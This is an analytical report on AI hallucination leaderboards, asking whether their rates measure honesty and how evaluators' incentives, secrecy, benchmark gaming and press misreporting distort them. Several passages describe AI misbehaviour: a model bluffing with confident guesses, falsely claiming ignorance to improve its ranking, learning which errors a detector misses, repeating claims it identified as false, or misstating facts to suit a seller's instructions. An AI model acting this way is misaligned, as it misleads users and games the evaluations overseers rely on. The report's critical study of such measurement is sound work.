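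If Hicks and colleagues are right, a chatbot's true statements show no more concern for truth than its false ones, so a high rank on a hallucination leaderboard wouldn't show that a model is honest. A model indifferent to truth would still do well on AA-Omniscience if it had an excellent memory, and on Vectara's leaderboard if it copied carefully. Their account also implies that models can't lie, since lying requires keeping track of the truth, so a good score on MASK wouldn't show honesty either.

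However, models do seem to keep track of the truth to some extent. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the consistency checks on their beliefs more often, which is hard to explain if models are simply indifferent to the truth. In its reasoning, Mythos 5.1 identified the conspiracy theories as false before repeating them. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, mostly on an early version of Opus 5. It reports that when the model invented facts, the descriptions sometimes labelled the content as a fabrication. Anthropic had chosen transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, and the descriptions come from another model, so the finding doesn't show how common this is. But a model that registers that it is inventing something has more information about truth than the bullshit account allows.

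However, a model can have the information without being guided by it. Anthropic was surprised by how often Opus 5 sounded certain of an answer when it was not. Frankfurt's description of bullshit fits those cases quite well. It seems better to apply the term to particular answers than to everything a model writes.

### What hallucination rates do capture

Those confident guesses support the best argument that hallucination rates do partly measure honesty. When someone flatly states a date, listeners assume the speaker has reason to believe it. A speaker who picked the date at random has misled them, even if the speaker had no belief about the date to contradict. Admitting ignorance is therefore part of honesty, and a test that rewards models for declining to answer partly measures honesty.

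Some evaluators already use "honesty" this way. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates language models for government use in Dutch, includes an "honesty" test in which a judge checks whether a model has acknowledged its limitations instead of confidently making up a wrong answer. Government offices have an interest in avoiding such made-up answers, which are close to what AA-Omniscience penalizes.

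A hallucination leaderboard tests bluffing better than MASK does. A model that invents a different date every time has no stable belief, so MASK never counts its answers as lies, while a recall test would usually mark them wrong. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create MASK, includes both MASK and a separate test of overconfidence in its dashboard of AI risks, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The overconfidence test compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on difficult academic questions.

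This argument defends part of premise 3, but only for recall tests. A summarization test gives the model the answer, so there is little it could fail to know. Even on a recall test, the hallucination rate counts both bluffs and sincere mistakes, and their proportions vary by model. When Kalai and colleagues had models answer each question twice, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 made similar numbers of errors, so their overall error rates didn't show that most of Gemini's errors looked like guesses and most of Claude's looked like settled but mistaken beliefs.

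A patient who gets the wrong dose is in equal danger whether the model made a mistake, guessed or lied. That is a good reason to measure false statements, but counting them doesn't measure honesty, and the difference affects what a buyer should expect next. If a model makes mistakes about doses, it will probably improve when it can consult a reference book. But a model that says whatever suits its instructions may get the dose right in every test and still misstate it when the instructions come from someone selling the drug.

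### Learning to say "I don't know"

Counting abstention as honesty means assuming that a model declines to answer because it doesn't know. That assumption needs checking once developers train models to do well on tests that reward declining.

Training a model to score well on a hallucination benchmark may also make it more honest, depending on what it learns. It might learn to decline when some internal sign indicates uncertainty, which would help users everywhere. Or it might learn to decline when a short, obscure question comes with a warning about wrong answers. That would help mainly on AA-Omniscience, because ordinary users seldom say they would rather hear "I don't know" than a wrong answer.

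Saying "I don't know" can also be false. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and gives them, answers 5 of the others wrongly, and declines the remaining 35. Its wrong-when-not-right rate is 5/40, or 12.5%. If it falsely claims not to know 10 of the answers it knows, it has 50 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 45 abstentions. Its rate improves to 5/50, or 10%, which moves it up the hallucination ranking. Its net score would drop from 55 to 45, but MASK would probably classify the false claims as evasion, which it doesn't count as lying.

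There is no evidence that any leading model claims not to know answers it does know on recall tests, and developers would have little reason to want this, because it would lower accuracy. Still, an evaluator can easily check abstentions by asking the model for its best guess on each question it declined. When Kalai and colleagues pushed GPT-5-mini to guess, only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so its original "I don't know" had mostly been sincere. If half of a model's forced guesses were right, its claims not to know would be much less credible. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate is the lowest on AA-Omniscience v1.1, but the rate alone doesn't show whether its abstentions were sincere.

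## What does it matter that one company runs the test?

Artificial Analysis keeps many of its questions private, so an outsider can't ask Gemini 4 Argon for its best guess on every question it declined. Vectara keeps its articles private too. When one company runs a test this way, it may profit from certain results, outsiders can't repeat its work, and the developers it ranks may find ways to game the test.

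### What the companies have to gain

Vectara ended the announcement of its new leaderboard with a sales offer, telling readers who need to reduce hallucinations that HHEM or Vectara's Hallucination Corrector "may be the solution you are looking for". HHEM also produced the hallucination rates in the announcement. Vectara therefore gains if customers think hallucination is common and accept HHEM as the standard way to measure it.

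The higher rates on the new articles suit that interest, but they don't show that it influenced the test. Vectara had a good reason to make the test harder, since the old one no longer separated the leading models. It also has no evident stake in whether Google, OpenAI or Anthropic comes first. Its employees helped write FaithBench and FaithJudge, which exposed HHEM's weaknesses, and a company set on protecting its detector would be unlikely to publish them. However, the most detailed error figures are for the free version of HHEM, not the one Vectara now sells.

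A good rank can help both Vectara and the model's developer. On Intel's undated testimonial page, *Vectara*, Vectara's chief technology officer, Amin Ahmad, praises the leaderboard result of an Intel model, Neural-Chat-7B. In the same statement, he also promotes Vectara's HHEM as the top hallucination detector on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. This is evidence of shared marketing, but not that anyone altered a score.

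Artificial Analysis' *FAQ* describes the company as independent and directs readers to its data access, custom benchmarking and advisory services. A developer that bought those services would be paying the company that ranks its models. It is unclear whether any ranked developer does. The company's home page lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others as organizations that publicly refer to its work, but this doesn't mean that they pay for it.

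The home page also names the company's investors. One is Adam D'Angelo, who has served on OpenAI's board. Another is Andrew Ng, whose company DeepLearning.AI disclosed this in its article about Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking Costs Climb*. These ties should be disclosed, but the results don't obviously favour OpenAI. At the start of November 2026, none of its models was in the top three for net score, accuracy or hallucination rate.

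Google has the most direct conflict of interest, because FACTS ranks Gemini against its competitors. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, but Google also published less flattering results, including Gemini 2.5 Flash's last place on the search test. A developer could gain an advantage without altering any scores by building tests around abilities it had already worked on. It is only a suspicion that this happened with FACTS.

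Bias can also arise when everyone acts in good faith. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) discuss companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models. Their main example is Scale AI. Its research arm runs the public MASK leaderboard, and its customers include OpenAI. Bansal and Maini say they don't see this bias in Scale's current rankings.

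To show how it could happen, they had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answer 10,000 instructions, and trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies' responses to 805 new queries. GPT-4o was almost evenly split, preferring the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time. Claude preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time.

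The two judges' preferences differed by nearly 12 points, though neither was told to favour anyone. The experiment can't show which judge was biased, because it has no neutral measure of which copy was better. It also tested general preferences, which depend more on taste than grading AA-Omniscience's short answers against an answer key does.

Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement". Artificial Analysis's statement could list the ranked developers that pay it, and Vectara's could list those it has commercial partnerships with. Epoch AI, a research group that also runs benchmarks, publishes the questions it asks before accepting paid work, including whether it will keep full editorial independence. A published policy doesn't prove that a company follows it, but it lets outsiders complain if the company doesn't.

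### What can an outsider repeat?

Vectara publishes its prompt, so a researcher can collect articles, ask models to summarize them and score the summaries with the free version of HHEM. The results won't be comparable with the published rates, because the articles will be different and the free detector misses many more hallucinations than the commercial one. The leaderboard once used the open-source HHEM, according to Ahmad's testimonial on Intel's site. A researcher can now pay for the commercial version, but still can't run it on Vectara's articles.

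Artificial Analysis makes more of its test available. It has published a sample of the version 1.1 questions, Jackson and colleagues printed the answering and grading prompts for version 1, and the current grader is an OpenAI model. Anthropic already runs the public questions on its own models. But the Artificial Analysis results page has a label for models with no public API (a service that lets other software use them). Outsiders can't test those models even on the public questions.

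Cost is another obstacle. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that startups and academic labs struggle to reproduce developers' results because reasoning models are so expensive to test.

Hallucination leaderboards are hard to repeat, as are many other AI benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues for the European Commission's research service, covers about 110 publications critical of AI benchmarks. One of those publications examined 24 language-model benchmarks and found that only four provided scripts for replicating the results. Because Eriksson and colleagues deliberately collected criticism, their review is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does.

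Organizations that run tests can be more open about them. Epoch AI, for example, lets readers see the task definitions for the benchmarks it runs, tests most models 16 times on one set of science questions, and shows a margin of error around each score.

### Why keep the test private?

Secrecy does help, because language models train on text from the internet and can memorize a test's questions and answers if they appear there. Eriksson and colleagues describe an experiment that tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that had appeared before September 5, 2021, but solved none of the easy problems added later. It probably solved the earlier ones from memory rather than through programming skill.

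Keeping the questions private protects AA-Omniscience well, because each one has a short answer that a model could memorize. Privacy protects Vectara's test less, because an article has no single correct summary and a developer that wanted a better rank wouldn't need Vectara's articles. It could generate several summaries of any article, score them with HHEM, Vectara's detector, and train its model on the highest-scoring ones. The detector is the part of the test most worth gaming, and it is available to everyone, since Vectara gives away one version and sells another. Training this way might make the model more faithful, but it might also teach the model which errors HHEM overlooks.

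The private questions are also not completely secret. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there. The developer then has the questions, though not the answer key, and readers have to trust it not to use them.

### A check on 86 models

Outsiders have some evidence about the private questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1. Artificial Analysis found that models' net scores on them closely match their net scores on the public questions, with a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models. Someone who tests a new model on the public questions can therefore expect its net score on the private ones to be fairly close. The result also makes it unlikely that the private questions differ greatly in kind from the published sample.

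The correlation leaves some room for differences between individual models, though. Suppose the 86 net scores had a standard deviation of 25 points. A correlation of 0.991 would then leave a typical scatter of about

25 × √(1 − 0.991²) ≈ 3.3 points.

Second and third place on the current leaderboard are two points apart, so a test on the public questions could easily reverse them. The published comparison also covers only the net score, so it doesn't show whether the hallucination rate, which has a different denominator, agrees as closely.

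Some of the agreement may come from how the company chose the public questions. In version 1, Jackson and colleagues released 10% of the questions, sampled so that models' results on the public set would closely match those on the full set. Artificial Analysis doesn't say in its methodology whether it selected the version 1.1 sample the same way.

A high correlation also can't reveal errors that affect both sets. The public and private questions share a prompt, a grader and a scoring formula. If the grader wrongly rejected one correct answer in ten, scores on both sets would fall and the correlation could still be 0.991. Only someone outside the company who checked the private questions, answers and grades could find such an error.

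Comparing the public and private scores at launch gives a baseline for detecting contamination. Developers had little chance to train on the public sample before then, so the two scores should have agreed. If a later model scored 60 on the public questions and 50 on the private ones, it would probably have learned some of the public answers. This check works only if Artificial Analysis keeps publishing the comparison.

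### Gaming by the companies being ranked

The best-documented case of gaming comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that the Arena let a few developers test many unreleased models privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

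Picking the best of many results raises a score even if no variant is better than the others. If 27 equally good models take a test and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of *σ*, the best score will on average be about 2*σ* better than their true score.

On Vectara's old set of 1,000 articles, *σ* was at most about 0.4 points for a model with a true rate of 1.5%. The luckiest of 27 such models could therefore have had a published rate of about 0.8%, low enough to rank above many of its rivals. On the new set, picking the luckiest of 27 models with a true rate of 10% would give a published rate of about 9.3% at best, which matters much less because the models' rates are further apart. Singh and colleagues studied only the Arena, so this calculation shows how private testing could affect Vectara's ranking and doesn't suggest that Vectara allowed it.

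Training on data similar to the test can raise a model's score much more than luck can. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third.

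Singh and colleagues also have a stake in this. Several work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. They disclose this in the paper, and their co-authors include researchers at several universities.

*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) describes an earlier case of this problem, from a 2015 image-recognition contest. One team reported a 10.2% relative improvement over the previous best result, but it had submitted 200 models to the test, more than all the other entrants combined.

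Developers can raise their scores on hallucination leaderboards by, for example, training a model to write shorter summaries or decline more questions. These tactics are hard to ban because brevity and declining to answer can also be reasonable. Private testing is easier to control. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every result permanently and limit each developer to a stated number of private variants, perhaps three at a time. Vectara and Artificial Analysis could adopt the same rules and state whether a developer can see a score before deciding to release it.

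### The Oxford checklist

Independent researchers can design poor tests too. In a review led from the Oxford Internet Institute, Bean and colleagues narrowed 46,114 conference papers down to 445 that introduced language-model benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts then assessed each benchmark's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers they reviewed defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar. In a summary of the review, they warn that many apparent wins could be due to chance.

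The assessments involved judgement. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a figure as low as 16% for statistical testing still indicates a widespread problem.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist. The table applies it to the two main hallucination leaderboards, based on their published descriptions.

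| Recommendation | Vectara | AA-Omniscience v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | Partly: exact scoring rule, but Vectara calls the result factuality | Mostly: exact formulas, but the company equates wrong answers with guesses |
| Measure only that | No: summary length, copying and refusals also affect the rate | No: the hallucination rate also depends on knowledge |
| Use representative material | Unclear: ten fields, but no explanation of how Vectara chose the articles | Partly: 42 topics, but deliberately difficult questions |
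| Explain any reused data | Unclear: no full list of sources | Yes: a summary of changes from version 1 |
| Prepare for contamination | Partly: private articles, but an available detector | Yes: private questions and a public sample for comparison |
| Use statistics to compare models | Partly: many articles, but no margins of error in the announcement | Partly: many questions, but one run per model |
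| Analyse errors | Partly: rates by field, length and complexity | Partly: scores by subject |
| Justify the test's validity | Partly: an argument that summaries are easy to check | Partly: an argument that the topics matter at work |

AA-Omniscience does better, largely because Artificial Analysis explains more of what it did. Neither measures only one thing, which is their most serious failing as evidence of honesty.

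Jackson and colleagues offer some evidence that their net score measures more than general ability. In version 1, gpt-oss-120b did well on the company's Intelligence Index but badly on AA-Omniscience, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the opposite. That comparison would be less informative today because Artificial Analysis now counts AA-Omniscience towards the index, so some agreement between the two scores is built in.

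### The case for open tests written by experts

Norman and colleagues, the Berkeley researchers who also studied the consistency of judge models, argue that hallucination tests should be repeatable, open and built with experts in each field. They consider a test open if its questions, code and scores are all public. They describe Vectara's leaderboard as open, even though Vectara now keeps both the articles and the judge's code private. The description may have suited the old version better.

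Their own experiment shows what can happen when experts are consulted too late. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a political consultant and a doctor 64 questions about elections and medical diagnosis. The consultant had helped write the election questions, but the researchers had written the medical ones without the doctor. Software then scored all the answers on 12 measures, several intended to detect hallucination.

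On the election questions, the consultant had a lower overall hallucination score than the model, as expected. On the medical questions, the doctor's score was considerably worse than the model's. The doctor's answers contained many more factual claims and no references, and the software treated both as warning signs. When the researchers asked for sources, the doctor named medical school.

The experiment is too small to support many conclusions about doctors or models. It involved one doctor and an old model, and four of the 12 measures were zero for every group of answers. But it clearly shows that software can give a precise hallucination score while measuring something else, in this case writing style. An expert involved from the start might have pointed out that doctors don't cite studies when they talk to patients.

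AA-Omniscience could have similar blind spots. People reviewed the questions that GPT-5 wrote for version 1, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers were lawyers, doctors or engineers. An expert might notice that a question has two defensible answers, or that the answer key is technically correct but worded in a way nobody in the profession would use.

Experts often charge several hundred dollars an hour. Norman and colleagues argue that this is little compared with the cost of training a model, and that developers can share good questions and reuse them for years. They doubt that the market will supply such tests, because a company that paid for one and published it would also help its competitors.

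Models may memorize public questions that are reused for years, which private tests are meant to prevent. But open and private tests can be used together. Norman and colleagues mainly want developers to have open tests to practise on before they submit a model for public evaluation, so the final questions can stay private. Experts could write two matching sets of questions, publish one and give the other to a university or an independent auditor, who would run the models and keep the answers.

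Artificial Analysis already has public and private question sets and would only need to let someone else run the private one. Vectara could keep its articles private and still let outside annotators check a random sample of summaries under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement would have to leave the annotators free to publish HHEM's error rates, whatever they found.

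## How do the rankings reach the press and policy?

Outside checks on a leaderboard help only readers who hear about them. Most people probably see hallucination rates in news stories, where a reporter has a sentence or two to explain what Vectara or Artificial Analysis measured.

### The first headlines, November 2023

Cade Metz reported Vectara's first ranking in The New York Times on November 6, 2023, under the headline "Chatbots May 'Hallucinate' More Often Than Many Realize". Vectara promoted the story on its website, and DT Next ran the text in India under the title *Beware*. Metz wrote that chatbots invent information at least 3% of the time and as much as 27%, even in situations designed to prevent it. The rate was about 3% for OpenAI's systems, about 5% for Meta's and just over 8% for Anthropic's Claude 2. Only one system, Google's Palm chat, had a rate of 27%.

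Metz kept the main caveats, reporting that the chatbots were summarizing news articles and that Simon Hughes, who led the project, saw no way to determine how often chatbots hallucinate in general. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the detector could itself make mistakes. Metz mistakenly called the detector another large language model, but the first HHEM was a classifier far smaller than a chatbot.

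The story also reported the researchers' view that rates may be higher on other tasks. That may be true, but a test of summaries is not evidence for it. Google DeepMind's FACTS results later showed only a weak link between how well models keep to a document and how well they recall facts.

Tom's Hardware's *AI Models Ranked By Hallucinations* printed Vectara's prompt and explained that eleven models had summarized over 800 short documents. Its headline went further than that and called ChatGPT "Best" and said Palm-Chat should sober up. The ranking of summaries led to an argument about honesty in the comments, where one reader called "hallucination" a euphemism for lies and another answered that a lie is a knowing falsehood. Anthropic encouraged the same connection when Metz asked for a response and its spokesperson said that making systems "helpful, honest and harmless" includes avoiding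 hallucinations.

### "Getting worse", May 2025

The best-known story about hallucination rates is probably *A.I. Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* (Metz and Weise, 2025), also in The New York Times. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, carried the full text as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025). The reporters drew on three tests and wrote that the newest reasoning systems were "generating more errors, not fewer". The table gives their figures for OpenAI's models, along with Vectara's rate for o1, which the story left out.

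| Test | Task | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA (OpenAI) | Questions about public figures | less than half of o3's rate | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA (OpenAI) | General factual questions | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| Vectara, old articles | Summaries of short texts | 2.4% | 6.8% | – |

o3 did worse than o1 on all three tests, so Metz and Weise were right that OpenAI's newer system hallucinated more than its predecessor. They also named each test and described its task. The claim about reasoning systems in general had weaker support. For DeepSeek, it rested on R1's 14.3% on Vectara's leaderboard, and annotators who checked a sample of R1's summaries found that most of the hallucinations were benign. The reporters described Vectara's test as measuring how often chatbots make up information, which is misleading because the test can count accurate statements as hallucinations, such as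 calling a Korean television show South Korean.

The trend didn't last, at least at OpenAI. GPT-5 soon did better than o3 on Vectara's old articles, and GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

In the Times story itself, an OpenAI spokesperson denied that hallucinations are "inherently more prevalent in reasoning models". A month later, Sanders, interviewed in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), argued that o3 hallucinates more because it takes "more swings at the plate". If so, o3 should also have given more right answers. A reader would then need both counts to judge the model, but the Times printed only the error rates.

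Other outlets then retold the story without going back to the tests. Tangermann, in *The AI Industry Has a Huge Problem*, described PersonQA only as an "in-house accuracy benchmark" and took o4-mini's 48% as evidence that the model was "terrible at telling the truth". Futurism published the article under the label "Lie to Me", and it concluded that hallucinations "have never been more widespread". If that refers to rates, the Times's figures contradict it. The leading models on Vectara's test had fallen from 3% in 2023 to 1% or 2%, and even R1 was well below Palm chat's 27%.

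The Week's *AI hallucinations are getting worse* drew on the Times, Futurism and PC Gamer, and it introduced hallucinations as "lies". A few sentences later it quoted the Times's statement that chatbots cannot decide what is true and what is false, which would mean they could be wrong repeatedly without lying.

All three stories also featured Vectara's chief executive, Amr Awadallah, and quoted his view that chatbots will always hallucinate. The Times described Vectara as a startup that builds AI tools for businesses and counted it among "independent companies and researchers". Vectara is independent of the developers it ranks, but the story didn't mention that it also sells a hallucination detector.

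A year later, the reported trend had reversed. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) began by conceding that AI tools "might be hallucinating less". It cited no leaderboard for this claim and no measurement of confidence to support its headline.

### The missing denominator

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is harder to report accurately than Vectara's because it is a share of only the questions that a model did not get fully right. Reporters often describe it as a share of everything the model says.

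Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model released in December 2025, scored 91%. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* warned that this "doesn't mean 91% of its total answers are false". VICE's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* gave a similar warning, and both outlets noted that the model was unusually accurate. But VICE put its explanation under a subheading that called the model accurate "Until It Starts Lying", although the test identified wrong answers and could not show whether the model was lying.

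Artificial Analysis supplied part of that interpretation. Jackson and colleagues describe the rate as the "proportion of incorrect guesses when the model does not know the answer". The formula only counts wrong answers, whatever their cause, but a reporter who follows the description closely will write about bluffing. TechRadar went a little further, describing cases in which "I don't know" would be the correct answer. Every question on the test has an answer, though "I don't know" may be the best reply for some models.

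The DeepLearning.AI article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* misstated the formula for the hallucination rate. It defined the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Under that definition, the model's right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the questions. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which was 46% of the total. The model therefore answered about 40% of all questions wrongly (88% of 46%), which fits the net score of 13 in the same article, allowing for rounding. Another DeepLearning.AI article, *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, used the correct definition.

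The mistake always makes a model look worse, and the effect grows with the model's accuracy. A model with 16% accuracy has a hallucination rate about 1.2 times the share of all questions it answers wrongly. At 54% accuracy, the rate is about 2.2 times that share.

Misreading the rate can also make a good result look worse than it is. Voss (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, published on the site Auton AI News in November, that Google's model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". Voss called this the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. For a model that meets that condition, a 4.2% rate means that it answered at most 2.3% of all the questions wrongly. Voss may also have confused Gemini 4 Carbon with Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis gave Carbon a rate of 11% and Argon a rate of 4%, though an update on November 7 may have changed the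 scores.

Some reports also leave out that the questions are deliberately difficult, which partly explains the low scores. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported "alarming weaknesses" because only four of 40 models had a net score above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) had been more careful in its launch announcement, writing that the best models were right only marginally more often than wrong "on the difficult questions that make up AA-Omniscience".

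### An old figure as news

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Vectara soon compared its hallucination rate with that of the earlier DeepSeek-V3. In May 2026 the South Korean outlet Digital Today reported the comparison as a current finding, calling R1 DeepSeek's "latest reasoning model" and giving the rates as 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3. Its source was a May 11 report in BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site.

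By then Vectara had changed the articles, the prompt and the judge, and DeepSeek had newer models. A more recent figure was easy to find in Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, published in April 2026. Its chart of Vectara's leading models listed DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with a hallucination rate of 5.3%.

Digital Today did explain that R1 tended to add context that wasn't in the source. It also mentioned that Vectara had checked the result with Google's FACTS method, but not that this method put R1's rate at only 3% to 4%. The story then used the old figure to warn investors in cryptocurrency-trading AI agents that the agents might act on a nonexistent partnership or a false contract address. It named several such projects without saying that any of them used R1. Vectara hadn't tested anything like trading, so its results can't show whether a model that adds the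 word "animated" to a summary of *Rio* would also invent contract addresses.

This mistake is easy to make because a leaderboard's web address stays the same when its contents change. A reporter who finds 14.3% in an old article and visits Vectara's leaderboard to confirm it will find results from a different test under the same name.

### Different tests on one scale

Writers who want to show that hallucination is widespread often cite several rates together. eWeek's *AI's Errors Are Increasing Despite Advances in Reasoning* listed Vectara's rates of up to 16.5% for o3, R1 and an IBM model, then added the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's finding that Grok 3 cited news incorrectly 94% of the time. Vectara checked each model's summary of a text it was given, while the Tow Center tested how well AI search tools identified news sources. The Tow Center's higher figure isn't evidence that errors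 are increasing.

Voss arranged the rates from easy tasks to hard ones. Summarization came first, with rates from Vectara's leaderboard of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5% for a model listed only as "Mistral", and 7% for GPT 5.4. AA-Omniscience followed, with 22% for the best model in Stanford HAI's report, and then came unnamed studies with rates above 60% in medicine and law. But the article's main figure, 4.2% on AA-Omniscience, is lower than two of the three summarization rates. A model can lower its rate on AA-Omniscience by declining questions, so the two leaderboards don't form a scale of difficulty.

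The same list has smaller errors. Stanford HAI's chart attributes the 3.3% to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a different model from Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Mistral" could mean any of several of the company's models. Voss also wrote that the best model hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions, which again ignores the rate's actual denominator.

Voronoi, a site for charts, combined results from a test of AI products with results from a test of models. It first cited the European Broadcasting Union's finding that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases evaluated. It then presented accuracy and hallucination rates from Artificial Analysis, claiming that they show what users encounter in "real-world deployments rather than theoretical benchmarks". But those rates come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that tests models without the web search that many assistants use.

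### What the AI Index made of the figures

These rankings come closest to policy through the AI Index, whose intended readers include policymakers. Its 2026 edition covers Vectara's leaderboard and AA-Omniscience under "factuality and truthfulness". Stanford HAI defines that heading broadly, to include producing accurate outputs, avoiding misleading statements and volunteering uncertainty "honestly". A reader using this definition could easily take either ranking as a measure of honesty.

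The main text rightly warns that the two scales "are not directly comparable", and the charts show why. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp has a hallucination rate of 5.3% on Vectara's leaderboard, while DeepSeek V3.2 has a rate of 82% on AA-Omniscience. It is implausible that the experimental version is about fifteen times more truthful.

Stanford HAI's description of Vectara's test is less reliable. Stanford HAI writes that the test measures how often models introduce false information, but HHEM flags unsupported statements whether or not they are false. Stanford HAI also says the documents come from the CNN/Daily Mail corpus, a collection of news stories. That partly fits the old articles, but the chart appears to use the new ones, because it is labelled HHEM-2.3 and gives Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the same 3.3% it had when Vectara launched them.

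This affects the comparison with the year before, when the top models' rates were between 1.3% and 2.9%. The new chart runs from 1.8% to 5.4%. Stanford HAI attributes the increase to "a different set of models", but the test also used longer articles, a stricter prompt and a new version of the judge, any of which could have raised the rates.

The report gives AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 22% to 94% across 26 models but omits the formula for calculating them. It says a lower rate implies that a model "is more knowledgeable or better at knowing when it is unsure". Claude 4.5 Haiku had the second-lowest rate in the chart because it declined questions rather than because it knew more.

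The worst error is in the chapter's highlights, which many readers will see first. One highlight combines results from two unrelated tests that the main text keeps separate. Its first sentence is that AI models struggle to distinguish knowledge from belief, and the next gives the range of 22% to 94%. The claim about belief comes from KaBLE, a test with 13,000 questions and 24 models, but the range comes from the other test. KaBLE examines, among other things, how models handle a false statement that the user claims to believe. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on tasks involving true beliefs and 64.4% when the user's belief was false.

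Other organizations repeated the highlight and added to the confusion:

- The United Nations University, in UNU's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, presented the 22% to 94% as results of a "striking new benchmark" on knowledge and belief. It then gave GPT-4o's KaBLE scores as results of "this test".
- AI Accelerator Institute's *The age of AI evangelism is over* named AA-Omniscience correctly, but explained its rates as failures to handle a user's false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's hallucination rate of 46% became a "46% collapse rate".
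- MyBusinessFuture's *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) told German companies that "Stanford benchmarked 26 foundation models". Artificial Analysis had done the testing, and Stanford HAI's chart credits it.

A company produced the figure by measuring how often models gave wrong answers to difficult questions. Readers who see it in one of these forms may think that a university measured how models respond to mistaken users.

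### Quoting a rate and acting on it

Stanford HAI writes that Artificial Analysis and similar evaluators "play a major role in shaping how model performance is perceived". That is probably right, but it is hard to show that a change in perception led to a particular decision. When Stanford HAI discusses the two leaderboards, it cites their rates as evidence about the state of the field and doesn't recommend any action based on them. The United Nations University does the same.

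Advice to businesses comes closer to being evidence of influence. AI Accelerator Institute used the rates in an article arguing that companies' procurement methods were out of date, and MyBusinessFuture addressed firms planning their AI budgets. It also reported that 74% of surveyed companies regard inaccuracy as a top AI risk. A company can worry about inaccuracy without choosing its models from a leaderboard, so the survey doesn't establish that the rankings affect purchases. Better evidence would be a tender that sets a maximum hallucination rate, or a record of a buyer rejecting a model because of its rate.

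A buyer who did act on AI Accelerator Institute's version might reject Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its 46% "collapse rate", even if they needed a model to challenge patients' mistaken beliefs. The 46% does not measure how the model treats such beliefs.

Voss describes several consequential decisions, all about particular false statements. A Munich court held Google liable in May 2026 for hallucinations in its AI Overviews, reasoning that the output was Google's "own statement". In an American case, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 over briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. Deloitte Australia partially refunded the government for a review with invented references. In Voss's account, these decisions depended on what a document contained and who was responsible for it, which a model's hallucination rate doesn't measure.

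The figures also appear in companies' own launch documents. According to Stanford HAI, nearly all leading developers report results on capability tests, but few report results on shared tests of responsible AI. Most entries are empty in its table of seven models and nine such tests. The table includes SimpleQA as its measure of factuality but not Vectara's leaderboard or AA-Omniscience, so it can't show how often developers cite those two.

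Anthropic reports AA-Omniscience results in its system cards, including the higher hallucination rate of Claude Opus 5. OpenAI published the PersonQA and SimpleQA figures that Metz and Weise used, and wrote that it needed more research to explain them. Both companies disclosed results that didn't flatter their new models, which is evidence of openness. They released the models anyway, so the disclosures aren't evidence that a score delayed a launch.

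Hallucination rates have their clearest effect on another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to the index in version 4.0, when the top two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were two points apart. Under the index's current weights, lowering a model's hallucination rate from 88% to 58% adds 1.5 points to its score. People who quote the index may therefore be repeating a score that depends partly on a hallucination rate without knowing it.

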